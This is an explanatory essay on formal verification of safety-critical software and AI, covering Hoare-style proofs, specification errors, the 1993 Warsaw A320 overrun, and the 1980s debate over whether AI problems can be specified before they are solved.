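# Formal verification of safety-critical AI systems: what it can prove, what it must assume, and whether intelligence can be specified in advance

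## What it means to prove that a system is safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system, or more exactly a mathematical model of one, satisfies a written specification. The field began with work on the logic of programs in the 1960s. Engineers have since applied formal verification to processor circuits, communication protocols, device drivers, compilers and operating-system kernels, and researchers now apply it to systems that contain machine learning. Some hope to use it on much more general AI systems.

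A proof that a system is safe needs a statement of what the system must do, a description of how it works, and assumptions about the world around it. Engineers can draw on physics and long experience to supply these for an aircraft's braking computer, but people disagree about whether anyone can supply them for an intelligent machine. In 2000, Chris Harper proposed a distinction between a problem's "natural science", the theory that explains and predicts the behaviour a solution needs, and its "design science", the methods for expressing a solution and refining it into an implementation.

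Interest in proof is strongest where failure would do the most harm. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, calls a system safety-critical if its failure could have consequences that people judge unacceptable, such as deaths, heavy economic loss or extensive environmental damage. Pacemakers and flight controls are the familiar cases, but Knight also includes the emergency telephone network, the compiler that translates flight software into machine code, and the program an engineer uses to calculate the stresses in a bridge. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched its whole area to computer-aided dispatch at once. The system worked at first but nearly stopped as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that the delays killed or harmed people.

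### Testing and proof

The ordinary way to gain confidence in a program is to run it on some inputs and look at the results. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, worked out how far this goes for one small component, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware has brought that particular circuit within reach, but numbers have grown too: two 64-bit numbers form 2^128 pairs, which no computer will ever work through. So a test is a sample, and a tiny one. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs and can never show that there are none. (The exception is a component with so few possible inputs that someone can try every one.)

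Testing also depends on knowing the correct result. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had more than 70,000 lines of code and ran on over 650 microprocessors. According to Knight, it passed only 48% of its system tests, and for many of the others the engineers could not determine whether it had passed.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Schoolchildren do the same when they prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the numbers as 2a and 2b and note that the sum is 2(a + b), which proves the claim for infinitely many pairs without adding up any of them. A proof about a program also covers every case, but only within the model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what such a proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between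 the formal description and the deployed system.

In this report, a specification is a precise statement of what the system itself must do, at its own inputs and outputs. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world, such as "the aircraft stops on the runway". The aircraft's braking computer has access only to sensor readings and commands, not to the runway. Engineers therefore need domain assumptions, such as that spinning wheels mean the aircraft has landed, to show that a system that meets the specification also meets the requirement. Validation means checking that the specification is the right one.

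A safety property is a statement that some bad event never happens. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of safety, since a car that never leaves the garage satisfies "the car never hits a pedestrian". Specifications therefore usually also include liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. There is also no agreed list of the bad events. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, records definitions of safety that range from "never above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen", and the participants found no single definition that covered them all.

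### A small program, proved

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out rules for proving properties of programs line by line. His main example was a program that divides by repeated subtraction. It takes two whole numbers, x and y, and finds how many times y goes into x (the quotient, q) and what is left over (the remainder, r).

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r:
    r := r − y
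    q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 as q goes from 0 to 3. The result is 3 with remainder 2.

The specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the program starts, which here is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. Whoever uses the program must ensure it. The postcondition is what must be true when the program ends, which here is x = r + y × q and 0 ≤ r < y.

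The proof turns on a statement that holds every time the computer reaches the top of the loop. Programmers call this a loop invariant. For this program it is

x = r + y × q, and r ≥ 0.

At the start, r equals x and q equals 0, so the first part becomes x = x + y × 0, which is true. The condition r ≥ 0 also holds, because the precondition requires x ≥ 0.

Now suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more. Hoare's rule for assignment is that a statement about a variable is true after the assignment if it was true beforehand with the new value in place of the variable. So x = r + y × q will hold after the pass if x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1) holds before it. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives r − y + y × q + y, which simplifies to r + y × q, and this equals x by the invariant. The second part of the invariant also holds after the pass, because the loop only runs when y ≤ r, so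 r − y cannot be negative.

When the loop stops, its condition is false, so r < y. This inequality and the invariant together are exactly the postcondition.

The proof must still show that the loop stops. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and r never drops below 0, so the loop runs at most x times. This step requires y > 0. Hoare's original theorem doesn't include that condition, and when y = 0 the program keeps subtracting zero forever. The theorem is still true because Hoare's rules describe a program's results only "provided that the program successfully terminates".

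### A proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the programmer had written a shorter postcondition, x = r + y × q. It looks reasonable because it is how one checks a long division by hand. The program above satisfies it, but so does the program with its loop deleted, which sets r to x and q to 0 and stops. For 17 divided by 5, that program gives 0, remainder 17, and the proof still succeeds because 17 = 17 + 5 × 0.

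Mistakes like this are easy to make. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, starts with a method for absolute value whose postcondition is that the result is at least zero, then points out that a method that always returns 0 would pass. A University of Maryland teaching file for Dafny has a method that puts two numbers in order. Its first postcondition is that the first output is no larger than the second, which a program could meet by ignoring its inputs and returning 0 and 42. The file then adds that each output must equal one of the inputs, and calls the method fully specified. But the specification still doesn't require the outputs to be the same two numbers as the inputs, so a program that is given 3 and 8 can return 8 and 8 and meet every condition.

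No verifier can find such an error on its own, because what the user wanted is not one of its inputs. Knight reports that defective specifications contribute to many serious failures.

The model can be wrong as well. The proof about division treated x and y as mathematical integers, which have no largest member. The Viper Project's *Basic Specifications*, a guide to another set of verification tools, gives an example of how integers on a real machine differ. A 32-bit integer can be as low as −2,147,483,648 but only as high as 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest value overflows and gives the same negative number, so an ordinary absolute-value function returns a negative result for exactly one of its four billion inputs. A proof over mathematical integers would miss this error, but a verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic catches it, and the programmer can then add a precondition that rules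 the value out.

### Four families of method

Nobody proves large programs by hand as above. Software called a verifier does part of the work. A verifier is sound if everything it declares proved is true of the model it was given. It is complete if it can, given enough time, settle every question in its class. An unsound verifier can approve a faulty system, and an incomplete one may fail to approve a good one. Verifiers are programs themselves, and they have bugs that make them unsound or incomplete. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes random tests of commercial tools that chip designers use to confirm that two versions of a circuit are equivalent. The tests found several errors of each kind, and in some cases the testers could turn a failure to prove something true into a "proof" of something false.

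In interactive theorem proving, a person writes the proof in a formal language, using a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, and a small kernel inside the assistant checks every step. The proof can be as intricate as the problem needs, but writing it takes a lot of work. The proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C code, take up around 165,000 lines. AI has begun to reduce that work. Donaldson dates a step change to the models of late 2025, which write formal proofs well enough that projects once reserved for specialist groups are becoming routine. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects bad proofs. The kernel cannot detect a bad specification, though, and Donaldson thinks careful review and testing of specifications matter more now than before.

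Model checking verifies a system without a written proof. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes how Clarke and Emerson, and separately Sifakis, developed the method in the early 1980s. The engineer describes the system as a set of states with permitted moves between them and writes the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For two trains that share a single track, G¬(C1 ∧ C2) means that trains 1 and 2 are never on it at the same time. An algorithm then searches the states. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of moves that led there, and some engineers use model checkers for this feature alone. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. A system of n components with m states each can have m^n states, so ten components with ten states each can have ten billion. Listing states one by one works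 up to about a million. By representing whole sets of states compactly, researchers were able to check systems with more than 10^20 states, and later more than 10^120, when the systems were regular enough.

The third family relies on SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true. To prove a claim about a program, the verifier uses the solver to search for values that satisfy the precondition but break the postcondition. If the solver establishes that there are none, the claim is proved. The tutorial for Dafny, a verifier of this kind, has a method that returns x + y and x − y, with the postcondition that the first is greater than x and the second smaller. Dafny rejects the method because y might be zero or negative, and accepts it once the precondition 0 < y is added. The user still has to supply specifications and,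 for loops, invariants like the one for division. Solvers rely on rules of thumb for harder formulas, so trivial details can determine whether a proof succeeds. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable can make a proof fail that went through the day before, and that Amazon's cloud division has encountered this problem in production code.

Abstract interpretation runs the program on coarse descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11, and that single calculation covers every possible x. For the method to be sound, the description must include every value that can occur, but it may also include values that cannot. For example, subtracting the interval 0 to 10 from itself gives −10 to 10, although x − x is always 0, so a tool that used only intervals would warn of a negative result that can never happen. Finer descriptions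 can reduce the number of these false alarms, but they take more computing time.

### Written software and trained networks

All four families were developed for software that people write. A neural network is also a program, and its basic operations are simple. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function, and repeats this over many layers. The programmer who wrote the division loop had a reason for every line, and the invariant expresses that reason in symbols. But nobody chooses a network's weights one at a time. A training algorithm adjusts them, often by the million or billion, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes engineers who had long complained that inspecting these numbers explains little about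 why a network gives a certain result. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of what happens inside networks, but not enough to give a verifier the equivalent of a loop invariant.

The specification is the harder gap. Division had an exact definition long before computers existed, but for a car's pedestrian detector, no formula over pixels separates the camera images that contain a pedestrian from those that don't. With such a formula, engineers would have little need to train a network. They have a set of labelled images instead, which fixes the right answer only for those images, while the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits. *Science of Safe AI* points out more generally that formal verification often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, because these typically have no analytical form.

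One product can contain both kinds of software. Donaldson's Keystone project aims to verify the programs that run large language models for many customers at once. These programs have an unusually clean specification, because the next word-fragment is an exact mathematical function of the weights and the text so far. Proving that the software computes this function correctly is difficult but familiar, since it is a proof about written code. The proof would hold whether the model's answers were true or dangerous. For the weights themselves, researchers have mostly had to settle for properties they can write down without defining the task, for example that a slight change in an image's brightness does not change the label the network gives it.

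## Harper's distinction between natural science and design science

In 2000, engineers were already worrying about how to specify learned systems. From 29 September to 2 October that year, members of the University of York's mailing list on safety-critical systems discussed "intelligent" machines such as self-driving cars. Ken Frith started the exchange by writing that the thought of applying formal proofs to such systems left him cold, and he asked how anyone could provide assurance for something that changes itself as it learns. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, answered that no known method came close to formal verification.

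Later that month Chris Harper, a doctoral student in robotics at the University of the West of England, offered an explanation of why formal methods were of so little use here, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000). His advice to anyone with a product to deliver was to remove the AI or isolate it. He meant the rest of the paper for researchers whose systems were ten or more years from use.

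### The argument

According to Harper, formal methods give developers a language for writing specifications, rules for checking that a specification is consistent, and rules for refining it into a program without adding errors. In his words, they teach "how to define a system, not what system to define". The proof takes the required behaviour as an axiom, so the formal method alone cannot establish that this behaviour is satisfactory. The division program with its loop deleted is a small example of this.

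He then argues that intelligence is a property of how a system behaves in its environment. His evidence comes from mobile robots of the 1960s and 1970s, which could stack blocks in rooms with plain walls but failed almost completely outdoors among everyday objects. In the early morning and late afternoon, the robots' own long shadows made them misjudge the shapes of objects, which seemed to appear and disappear.

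Harper reasons that if intelligence depends on the environment, designing it requires a theory of what happens in that environment. He calls this natural science because the theory does not depend on the technology used to build a solution. The theory usually comes from physics, though AI has drawn on psychology and biology. Formal methods belong to design science. Harper thinks a dependable solution generally needs a well-developed natural science first, and that safety researchers had spent twenty years on design science because it was so hard.

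Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Harper holds that a theory about the world can survive tests but cannot be proved, because a later test may refute it. A proof that a program matches its specification, however, stays valid as long as neither changes. Harper concludes that it is a mistake to demand the certainty of such a proof from a theory of intelligent behaviour.

Harper's main example is a specification of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) used it in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* to demonstrate a formal specification language. In the version they published in 1994, Harper counted about 5 pages on how to model collision avoidance and about 20 on the notation. He admitted that page counts were a crude measure, and they are weak evidence that the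 paper neglected the problem. Its purpose was to present a language, and it could describe the problem briefly because control theory already supplied a model, the feedback loop.

Other researchers in the field also stressed the environment. In *Requirements Capture*, Thompson, Whalen and Heimdahl call it essential to understand how the sensors, actuators and physical process behave, and they cite several earlier papers that made this point, including Leveson's. Harper's complaint does have some support. *A roadmap of Problem Frames research* reports the view that parts of software engineering lack the "thick layer of knowledge" about particular kinds of product that distinguishes a bridge engineer from a naval engineer.

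Harper chose his two terms "for want of better expressions", and both already had other meanings. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon contrasted the natural sciences, which study how things are, with design, which concerns how things ought to be to meet a goal. Working out how a collision-avoidance system should behave is design for Simon, but Harper puts it under natural science. Salvatore March and Gerald Smith divided information technology research by activity in 1995, with natural scientists proposing and justifying theories and design scientists building and evaluating artefacts. Trying out a robot in a real office to see if it copes would be design science for them, but Harper treats it as a test of a natural-science theory.

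### Assumptions, specifications and requirements

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson had drawn a more exact line a few years earlier, in a 1997 paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave describes its message about requirements as being that the environment "is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, states the central relationship in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

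E stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone. Jackson insists on this because any further fact about the world needed to derive R would be another assumption and would belong in E.

He illustrates the scheme with a lift. Suppose the requirement is that a rising car stops within half an inch of the floor. The computer has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch the motor on and off, and it can read a sensor at each floor. Jackson lists these facts about the equipment:

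- When the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- After the motor goes off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The specification is to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car then rises 8 inches and halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which proves the requirement. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for 12 inches, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

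In these terms, Harper's design science turns S into a program, and his natural science supplies E. But Harper also expects natural science to determine which behaviour is "required", a point on which the scheme is clearer than he is. Physics can predict how far a lift will coast, but how large a step passengers should have to put up with is a decision about what people want, so it belongs in R.

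For a pedestrian detector, E would include a formula stating which images the camera produces when someone is in the road, but nobody has that formula. Jackson warns that even ordinary words cause trouble when engineers try to write such statements. Airline software needs a definition of a flight, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts, or whether one flight can have two legs on different planes. He thinks that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, finds that checking requirements still depends heavily on knowledge of the particular field.

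### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. Harper used the accident to argue that a system's correct decision can still end in disaster. He wrote his summary of the accident partly from memory and asked readers for corrections, and it does contain some errors.

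The aircraft had three ways of slowing down. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), each would work only under certain conditions:

| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels that cut the wings' lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing-gear legs, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots |
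| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed |

(Elsewhere the report gives 72 knots for the wheel brakes as well.)

The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes started about four seconds after that. The aircraft was still travelling at 72 knots when it ran off the runway.

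The accident has since become a teaching example for Zave and Jackson's scheme. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, apply it to the thrust reversers, though they have the reversers wait for the wheels to turn. With the condition from the accident report, the argument is as follows:

- R: the reversers are available if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
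- S: the reversers are available if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- E: both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from E and S, and the system met S throughout the landing. But for nine seconds half of E was false, because the aircraft was on the ground and its shock absorbers were not compressed. The other half, that compressed shock absorbers mean the aircraft is on the ground, still held, and this is the half that prevents the reversers from opening in flight.

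Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, explained the delay in braking in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that at 152 knots, about the speed at first contact, the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight and the wheels only 7.3. Compressing one shock absorber took at least 6.3 tonnes, so compressing both took about 12.6. The load on the wheels didn't reach that until the aircraft had slowed to about 143 knots, and Leyman calculated that even a level landing would have delayed braking by about four seconds. The spoilers' other condition wasn't met either, because the tyres were skimming over standing water and the wheels did not spin fast enough.

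Harper wrote that the wheel brakes had been waiting for an even load, but in fact they depended on wheel speed. He also named an air traffic control error as the principal cause, because the pilots had received the wrong wind information. The commission found that the tower's wind data were out of date but attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the cockpit instruments displayed the wind during the approach. The commission added that features of the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operating manual gave too little information about landing distances at higher speeds.

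Harper concluded that the design had no flaw. If the brakes had worked on one side only, he argued, the aircraft might have veered off the runway, so it was right to wait for an even load. This argument is fair for the wheel brakes but less convincing for the spoilers, which reduce the lift and so press the wheels down. Leyman also notes that Airbus's A330 and A340 need only one main leg and the nose leg on the ground. His table suggests that this rule alone would have stopped the A320 after 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. (His text gives 2,510 metres, but in the table that figure also assumes that the tyres were gripping properly.) A margin of 55 metres is small for a model that relies partly on estimated values, so we can say only that the rule might have prevented the accident.

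Others disagreed about what to call the problem. Ladkin (1996), in *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control*, recalls that he first suggested it was a failure in specifying the requirements. Peter Mellor, a software safety expert, held that a system that behaves undesirably has a design fault, whether in software or hardware. Leyman objected that no design can tolerate every kind of misuse.

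Leyman found that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots when they expected sudden changes in wind, which left a margin of 3 knots. Airbus's own manual allowed 15, which left 8. The crew crossed the start of the runway at about 29 knots above normal. The assumption about the shock absorbers was therefore true within the speed limits, but only narrowly, and someone had to make sure that pilots stayed within them. Harper was right that software can do exactly what its designers specified and still fail to prevent an accident. But part of what he called a disturbance from the environment resulted from choices by the pilots, Lufthansa and Airbus.

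### Formal models of the environment

Harper sometimes overstates his first premise. He writes that formal methods deal with a system's structure and not its behaviour, but model checkers verify behaviour, as in the example of the two trains on a single track. Engineers can also include the environment in the model, with equations for how a train brakes or an aircraft turns, and prove that the system and its surroundings together never reach a dangerous state.

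Harper's own research was in design science. He wanted to design robots using a technique that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov invented in the 1890s. The designer looks for a quantity that is zero when the system is at its goal and, everywhere else, is positive and always falling. If there is such a quantity, the system must approach its goal.

Suppose a robot steers toward a target and reduces its heading error, e, at a rate proportional to the error's size, so that de/dt = −ke for some positive k. If V = e², then dV/dt = 2e × de/dt = −2ke², which is negative unless e is zero, so the error dies away. Now suppose a disturbance d, such as wind, also acts on the robot and is never larger than D in either direction. The equation becomes de/dt = −ke + d, and dV/dt = −2ke² + 2ed. This is still negative whenever the size of the error is greater than D/k. The robot may never point exactly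 at its target, but its error will shrink toward D/k or less. Harper valued stability theorems for giving an explicit limit on how much disturbance a system can tolerate.

This is a proof about behaviour in an environment, and it is as permanent as a proof about a program. But it assumes that the wind will stay below D and that the real steering obeys the equation, and only measurements can support those assumptions. Formal models of the environment therefore show that proofs are not limited to program structure, but Harper's main point still holds because the claims about the world are now axioms of the proof.

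Stating assumptions explicitly is still useful. Once engineers have written down "the wind will not exceed D", they can compare it with weather records, or fit a sensor that warns them when the wind exceeds D. The assumption about the A320's shock absorbers was harder to question while it remained implicit in the braking logic. But formalisation cannot supply an assumption that nobody has thought of. John Fox, who worked on AI in medicine, made this argument in 1993, in a passage that MIRI quotes. He wrote that the soundness guaranteed by formal techniques can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that will arise in use. He added that all real systems are open to some extent, so their designers can never list everything that might affect them.

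### How much proof to ask for

Harper considered the rigour of formal proof "neither possible nor necessary" for theories of behaviour. He pointed out that the flight-control software of modern airliners uses Newton's mechanics, although physicists have known for a century that Einstein's theory is more accurate. Nobody thinks this makes the aircraft unsafe.

The example is good, but it also shows that engineers know much more about mechanics than about intelligence. Einstein's theory gives the size of the error in Newton's, which is less than one part in a trillion at an airliner's speed of 250 metres per second. Engineers can use Newton's theory, though it is strictly false, because they know where it fails and by how much. In 2000 they had no comparable knowledge about theories of intelligent behaviour, so such a theory could pass many tests and then fail badly in an untested situation.

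Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable. But a regulator who approves an aircraft needs some reason to expect that the theory behind it will hold on the next flight, and past tests provide one only if the past is some guide to the future. Popper's critics have long raised this objection. Harper needs to assume that a theory deserves more trust after surviving severe tests, which Popper rejected.

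Harper left open how many serious attempts at refutation a theory should survive before engineers could rely on it, and he asked the safety community to discuss the question. He treated it as separate from measuring how often a system fails. He also doubted that intelligent systems could meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. His argument shows that it would be wrong to reject a theory of intelligence merely because nobody can prove it, but it gives no reason to accept one.

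The contrast between the two standards is also less sharp than Harper makes it. A proof about a program is permanent as mathematics, but whether a physical computer will run the program correctly is an empirical question. Jackson explains that programmers can usually ignore this because engineers have built computers so carefully that the programming manual is reliable for practical purposes. Every safety argument, whether for a braking computer or an intelligent robot, therefore contains some parts that engineers can prove and others that only evidence, such as test results, can support.

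### The bet on behaviour-based robots

Harper also predicted which natural science would succeed. What he called "classic" AI collected sensor data into a single model of the world, planned a series of actions, and carried them out. When the surroundings changed quickly, the model was out of date before the robot could act. Nancy Leveson had told the mailing list about a ride in an automated car at a demonstration in the United States. The car suddenly turned left on a straight, empty road, and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow about four inches wide had confused the vision system. Harper suspected that the car had the same weakness as the early robots, though he was guessing about its design.

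Harper favoured the "behaviour-based" approach that the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in the 1980s. Brooks built robots from simple modules that each handled one task, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, and connected each module directly to the sensors it needed. Higher modules could override lower ones, and the robots needed no central model of the world. Harper thought the most advanced robot of this type was one that Jonathan Connell built to collect empty drink cans in a working office, where it avoided people walking in and out. He expected simple, separate modules to be easier to analyse for safety, and he hoped to prove that each one was stable.

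This only partly answered Frith. The modules Harper describes respond to their inputs in fixed ways, so a proof about one of them remains valid. But a system that keeps learning becomes a new version each time it changes, and Harper himself notes that every new version needs a new proof.

Harper thought that industrial use might be as much as ten years away. At the time, his method had worked in simulations of a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, and he planned to try it next on mobile robots and then perhaps on model helicopters. He and Alan Winfield published a method for provably stable behaviour-based control in 2006, but by 2010 it had not become an established way to build safety-critical machines. Behaviour-based robotics did have one great commercial success, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded, introduced it in 2002 and sold millions.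 But a vacuum cleaner does little harm when it bumps into a chair leg, so engineers can learn little from its success about safety-critical uses.

Most of the field turned to machine learning instead. Harper had noticed that this shift was already under way, and did not entirely agree with researchers' reasons for it. The driverless cars that now carry paying passengers use trained networks to recognise their surroundings, and many keep a constantly updated model of the road and plan a path through it. This is closer to the approach Harper expected to fail, but much faster computers and learning from huge numbers of examples have made it workable.

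Harper's distinction doesn't depend on this bet, since he could have been right that a natural science of intelligence was needed and wrong about which one would succeed. The way the bet failed is a greater problem for him, because engineers obtained capable behaviour without first finding a theory that explained it, and he had said that a dependable system generally needs such a theory. He could reply that a capable system isn't necessarily dependable. But Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks had already argued in the 1980s that AI programmers often learn what the problem is by building something and watching it run.

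## Whether a problem must be specified before it is solved

If programmers learn what a problem is by building something and watching it run, they cannot begin with a specification, as formal verification asks them to. Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, described three ways to develop a program:

- **Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify (SPIV).** The programmer starts from a complete formal specification and proves that the program meets it.
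- **Complete Specification And Testability (SAT).** The programmer still starts from a complete specification but gives up the proof. Instead, for every run of the program, there must be a definite way to tell whether the result was correct. (This SAT is unrelated to the "satisfiability" in SMT solvers.)
- **Run-Understand-Debug-Edit (RUDE).** The programmer builds something, runs it, works out why it behaved as it did, changes it, and goes round again. There is no complete specification at the start.

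Partridge and Wilks thought that SPIV was an ideal nobody could follow on practical projects, that software engineers worked by SAT, and that RUDE was the natural method of AI. They complained that many AI researchers were embarrassed by RUDE and tried to imitate the other methods. They ranked six attitudes, from "only properly proved programs are OK" down to accepting any working demonstration, and remarked that the people at each level scorned everyone below.

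### The case for specifying first

Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, predicted that before the end of the decade programmers would build the most demanding systems of 1972 with a few percent of the labour then needed and almost no bugs. He expected much of the saving to come from avoiding debugging. Programmers would develop the proof and the program together, using what the proof required to work out the code.

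Suppose the programmer writing the division program starts with only the postcondition, x = r + y × q and 0 ≤ r < y. Setting r to x and q to 0 satisfies everything except r < y. So the programmer takes the part that is easy to satisfy as the loop invariant and writes a loop that runs while the remaining part is false, that is, while y ≤ r. Each pass must lower r, and the obvious amount is y. To keep the equation true, q must then rise by 1. These steps complete the program and also prove it correct.

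Hoare said in 1981 that an unclear specification is one of the surest signs of a deficient program, and that both faults should be removed before a project begins. David Gries was more cautious. His textbook of the same year taught Dijkstra's approach, but he admitted that the approach had worked only on small programs. He expected it to work on large ones within ten years, and he wanted proofs to mix formality with common sense.

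Partridge and Wilks quote Dijkstra as saying that a programmer need only consider "intellectually manageable problems". Dijkstra's word in the lecture was "programs", which changes the meaning. He was asking programmers to avoid convoluted solutions, and he assured them that any problem a computer could solve would still have manageable solutions. But he added, as an article of faith, that people can solve a problem satisfactorily only if its solution divides neatly into parts. He expected many problems that looked intractable to turn out to have such a solution.

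In *Teaching Computing Science* (Dijkstra, Parnas and colleagues, 1989), a printed debate about how universities should teach programming, Dijkstra called the specification a "firewall" between two questions. The "pleasantness problem" is whether we would like to have a system that meets the specification, and the "correctness problem" is how to design one. Without the firewall, a programmer who gets an odd result can't tell whether the program or the goal is wrong.

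### The argument from natural language

Partridge and Wilks saw two conclusions that a strict believer in SPIV could draw about AI. One was that nobody should attempt problems without a formal specification. They called this an open question, though few AI researchers would accept it. The other, which they thought was false, was that the specifications were missing only because of present ignorance, so researchers should work on the formalism first and program later.

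Their reason was that both SPIV and SAT need the correct behaviours to form a decidable set. A set is decidable if some procedure can determine in finite time whether any given candidate belongs to it. The correct results of division are decidable, because anyone can check a proposed quotient and remainder against the postcondition.

Partridge and Wilks argued that the meaningful sentences of English do not form a decidable set. Whatever description a linguist gives, speakers can produce a meaningful sentence outside it, and they do so easily in everyday life. For example, a description written in 1986 would have excluded "she googled the restaurant". Partridge and Wilks therefore objected to Noam Chomsky's successors in linguistics, such as Gerald Gazdar, who required a grammar to cover a decidable set.

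The observation about English is right, but decidability is not quite the concept it needs. There are only finitely many sentences of up to 100 words from a given dictionary, and every finite set is decidable, because a procedure could in principle look up each candidate in a list. But nobody could write the list, and speakers would disagree about it and keep changing their minds. A property can also be exact without being decidable. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Yet programmers can prove that particular programs stop, as with the division loop. So a proof needs an exact statement, while SAT's tests need a decidable one. The example of English does support the simpler claim that there is no fixed standard of meaning to which a complete specification could hold a program, which is enough for the conclusion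 about language.

Their second argument was that no striking examples existed of useful AI programs that people trusted because of a proof. But the lack of examples in 1986 is weak evidence about what is possible. They also cited De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that even mathematicians' proofs depend on social standards.

In place of correctness, Partridge and Wilks proposed adequacy. A sentence may have several more or less adequate interpretations, depending on the context, and a program that finds a good one has done its job. The programmer would explore the problem with a series of working programs until one was adequate. They admitted that a random search would probably fail and that RUDE still lacked the techniques to guide it:

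| Missing technique | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Decompiling | Work back from a program's behaviour to the structure that produces it |
| Stepwise abstraction | Repeat this to reach more general descriptions |
| Structured growth | Extend a program without making it steadily more disordered |
| Adequacy validation | Establish that a program is good enough |
| Controlled modification | Plan changes using the other techniques |

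They said that a version of RUDE that produced reliable and comprehensible programs was "not close at hand". For safety, the most serious gap is adequacy validation. They suggested that adequacy might mean the absence of major inadequacies, but someone then has to say which failures are major, and an engineer who writes one down, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, has begun a specification.

### What kind of work AI is

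Others doubted that AI needed a method of its own. A summary in Partridge (1990), *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?*, reports that Roger Needham saw no real difference between AI and chemical engineering and advised researchers to stop worrying about foundations. Karen Sparck Jones also treated AI programming as engineering, but agreed that adequacy differs from what software engineers call correctness.

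Bundy gave a different answer in *The Nature of AI* (1983), before Partridge and Wilks wrote. He distinguished what he called mainstream AI, which investigates computational techniques that might produce intelligent behaviour, from building commercial products and studying human thought. He compared mainstream AI to applied mathematics, which develops methods that physicists and engineers use. Rogers Hall and Dennis Kibler argued in 1985 that much of the apparent confusion in AI came from researchers' different aims, and they asked researchers to state those aims when reporting results.

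Bundy's view narrows the dispute, although he was not writing about proof, because a technique can have an exact specification even when its application has none. A programmer can prove that a search procedure finds the shortest route through any map it is given, and the proof holds even if the map is inaccurate or the traveller wants a different route.

In *Book reviews* (Easterbrook and Krause, 1992), Steve Easterbrook criticised a later book in which Partridge repeated the case for RUDE, objecting that Partridge confused science with engineering. A doctoral student's program tests an idea, and nobody intends to use it, so it need not be properly engineered. He thought commercial systems become feasible only once people understand the principles, which is close to Harper's view that natural science must come first.

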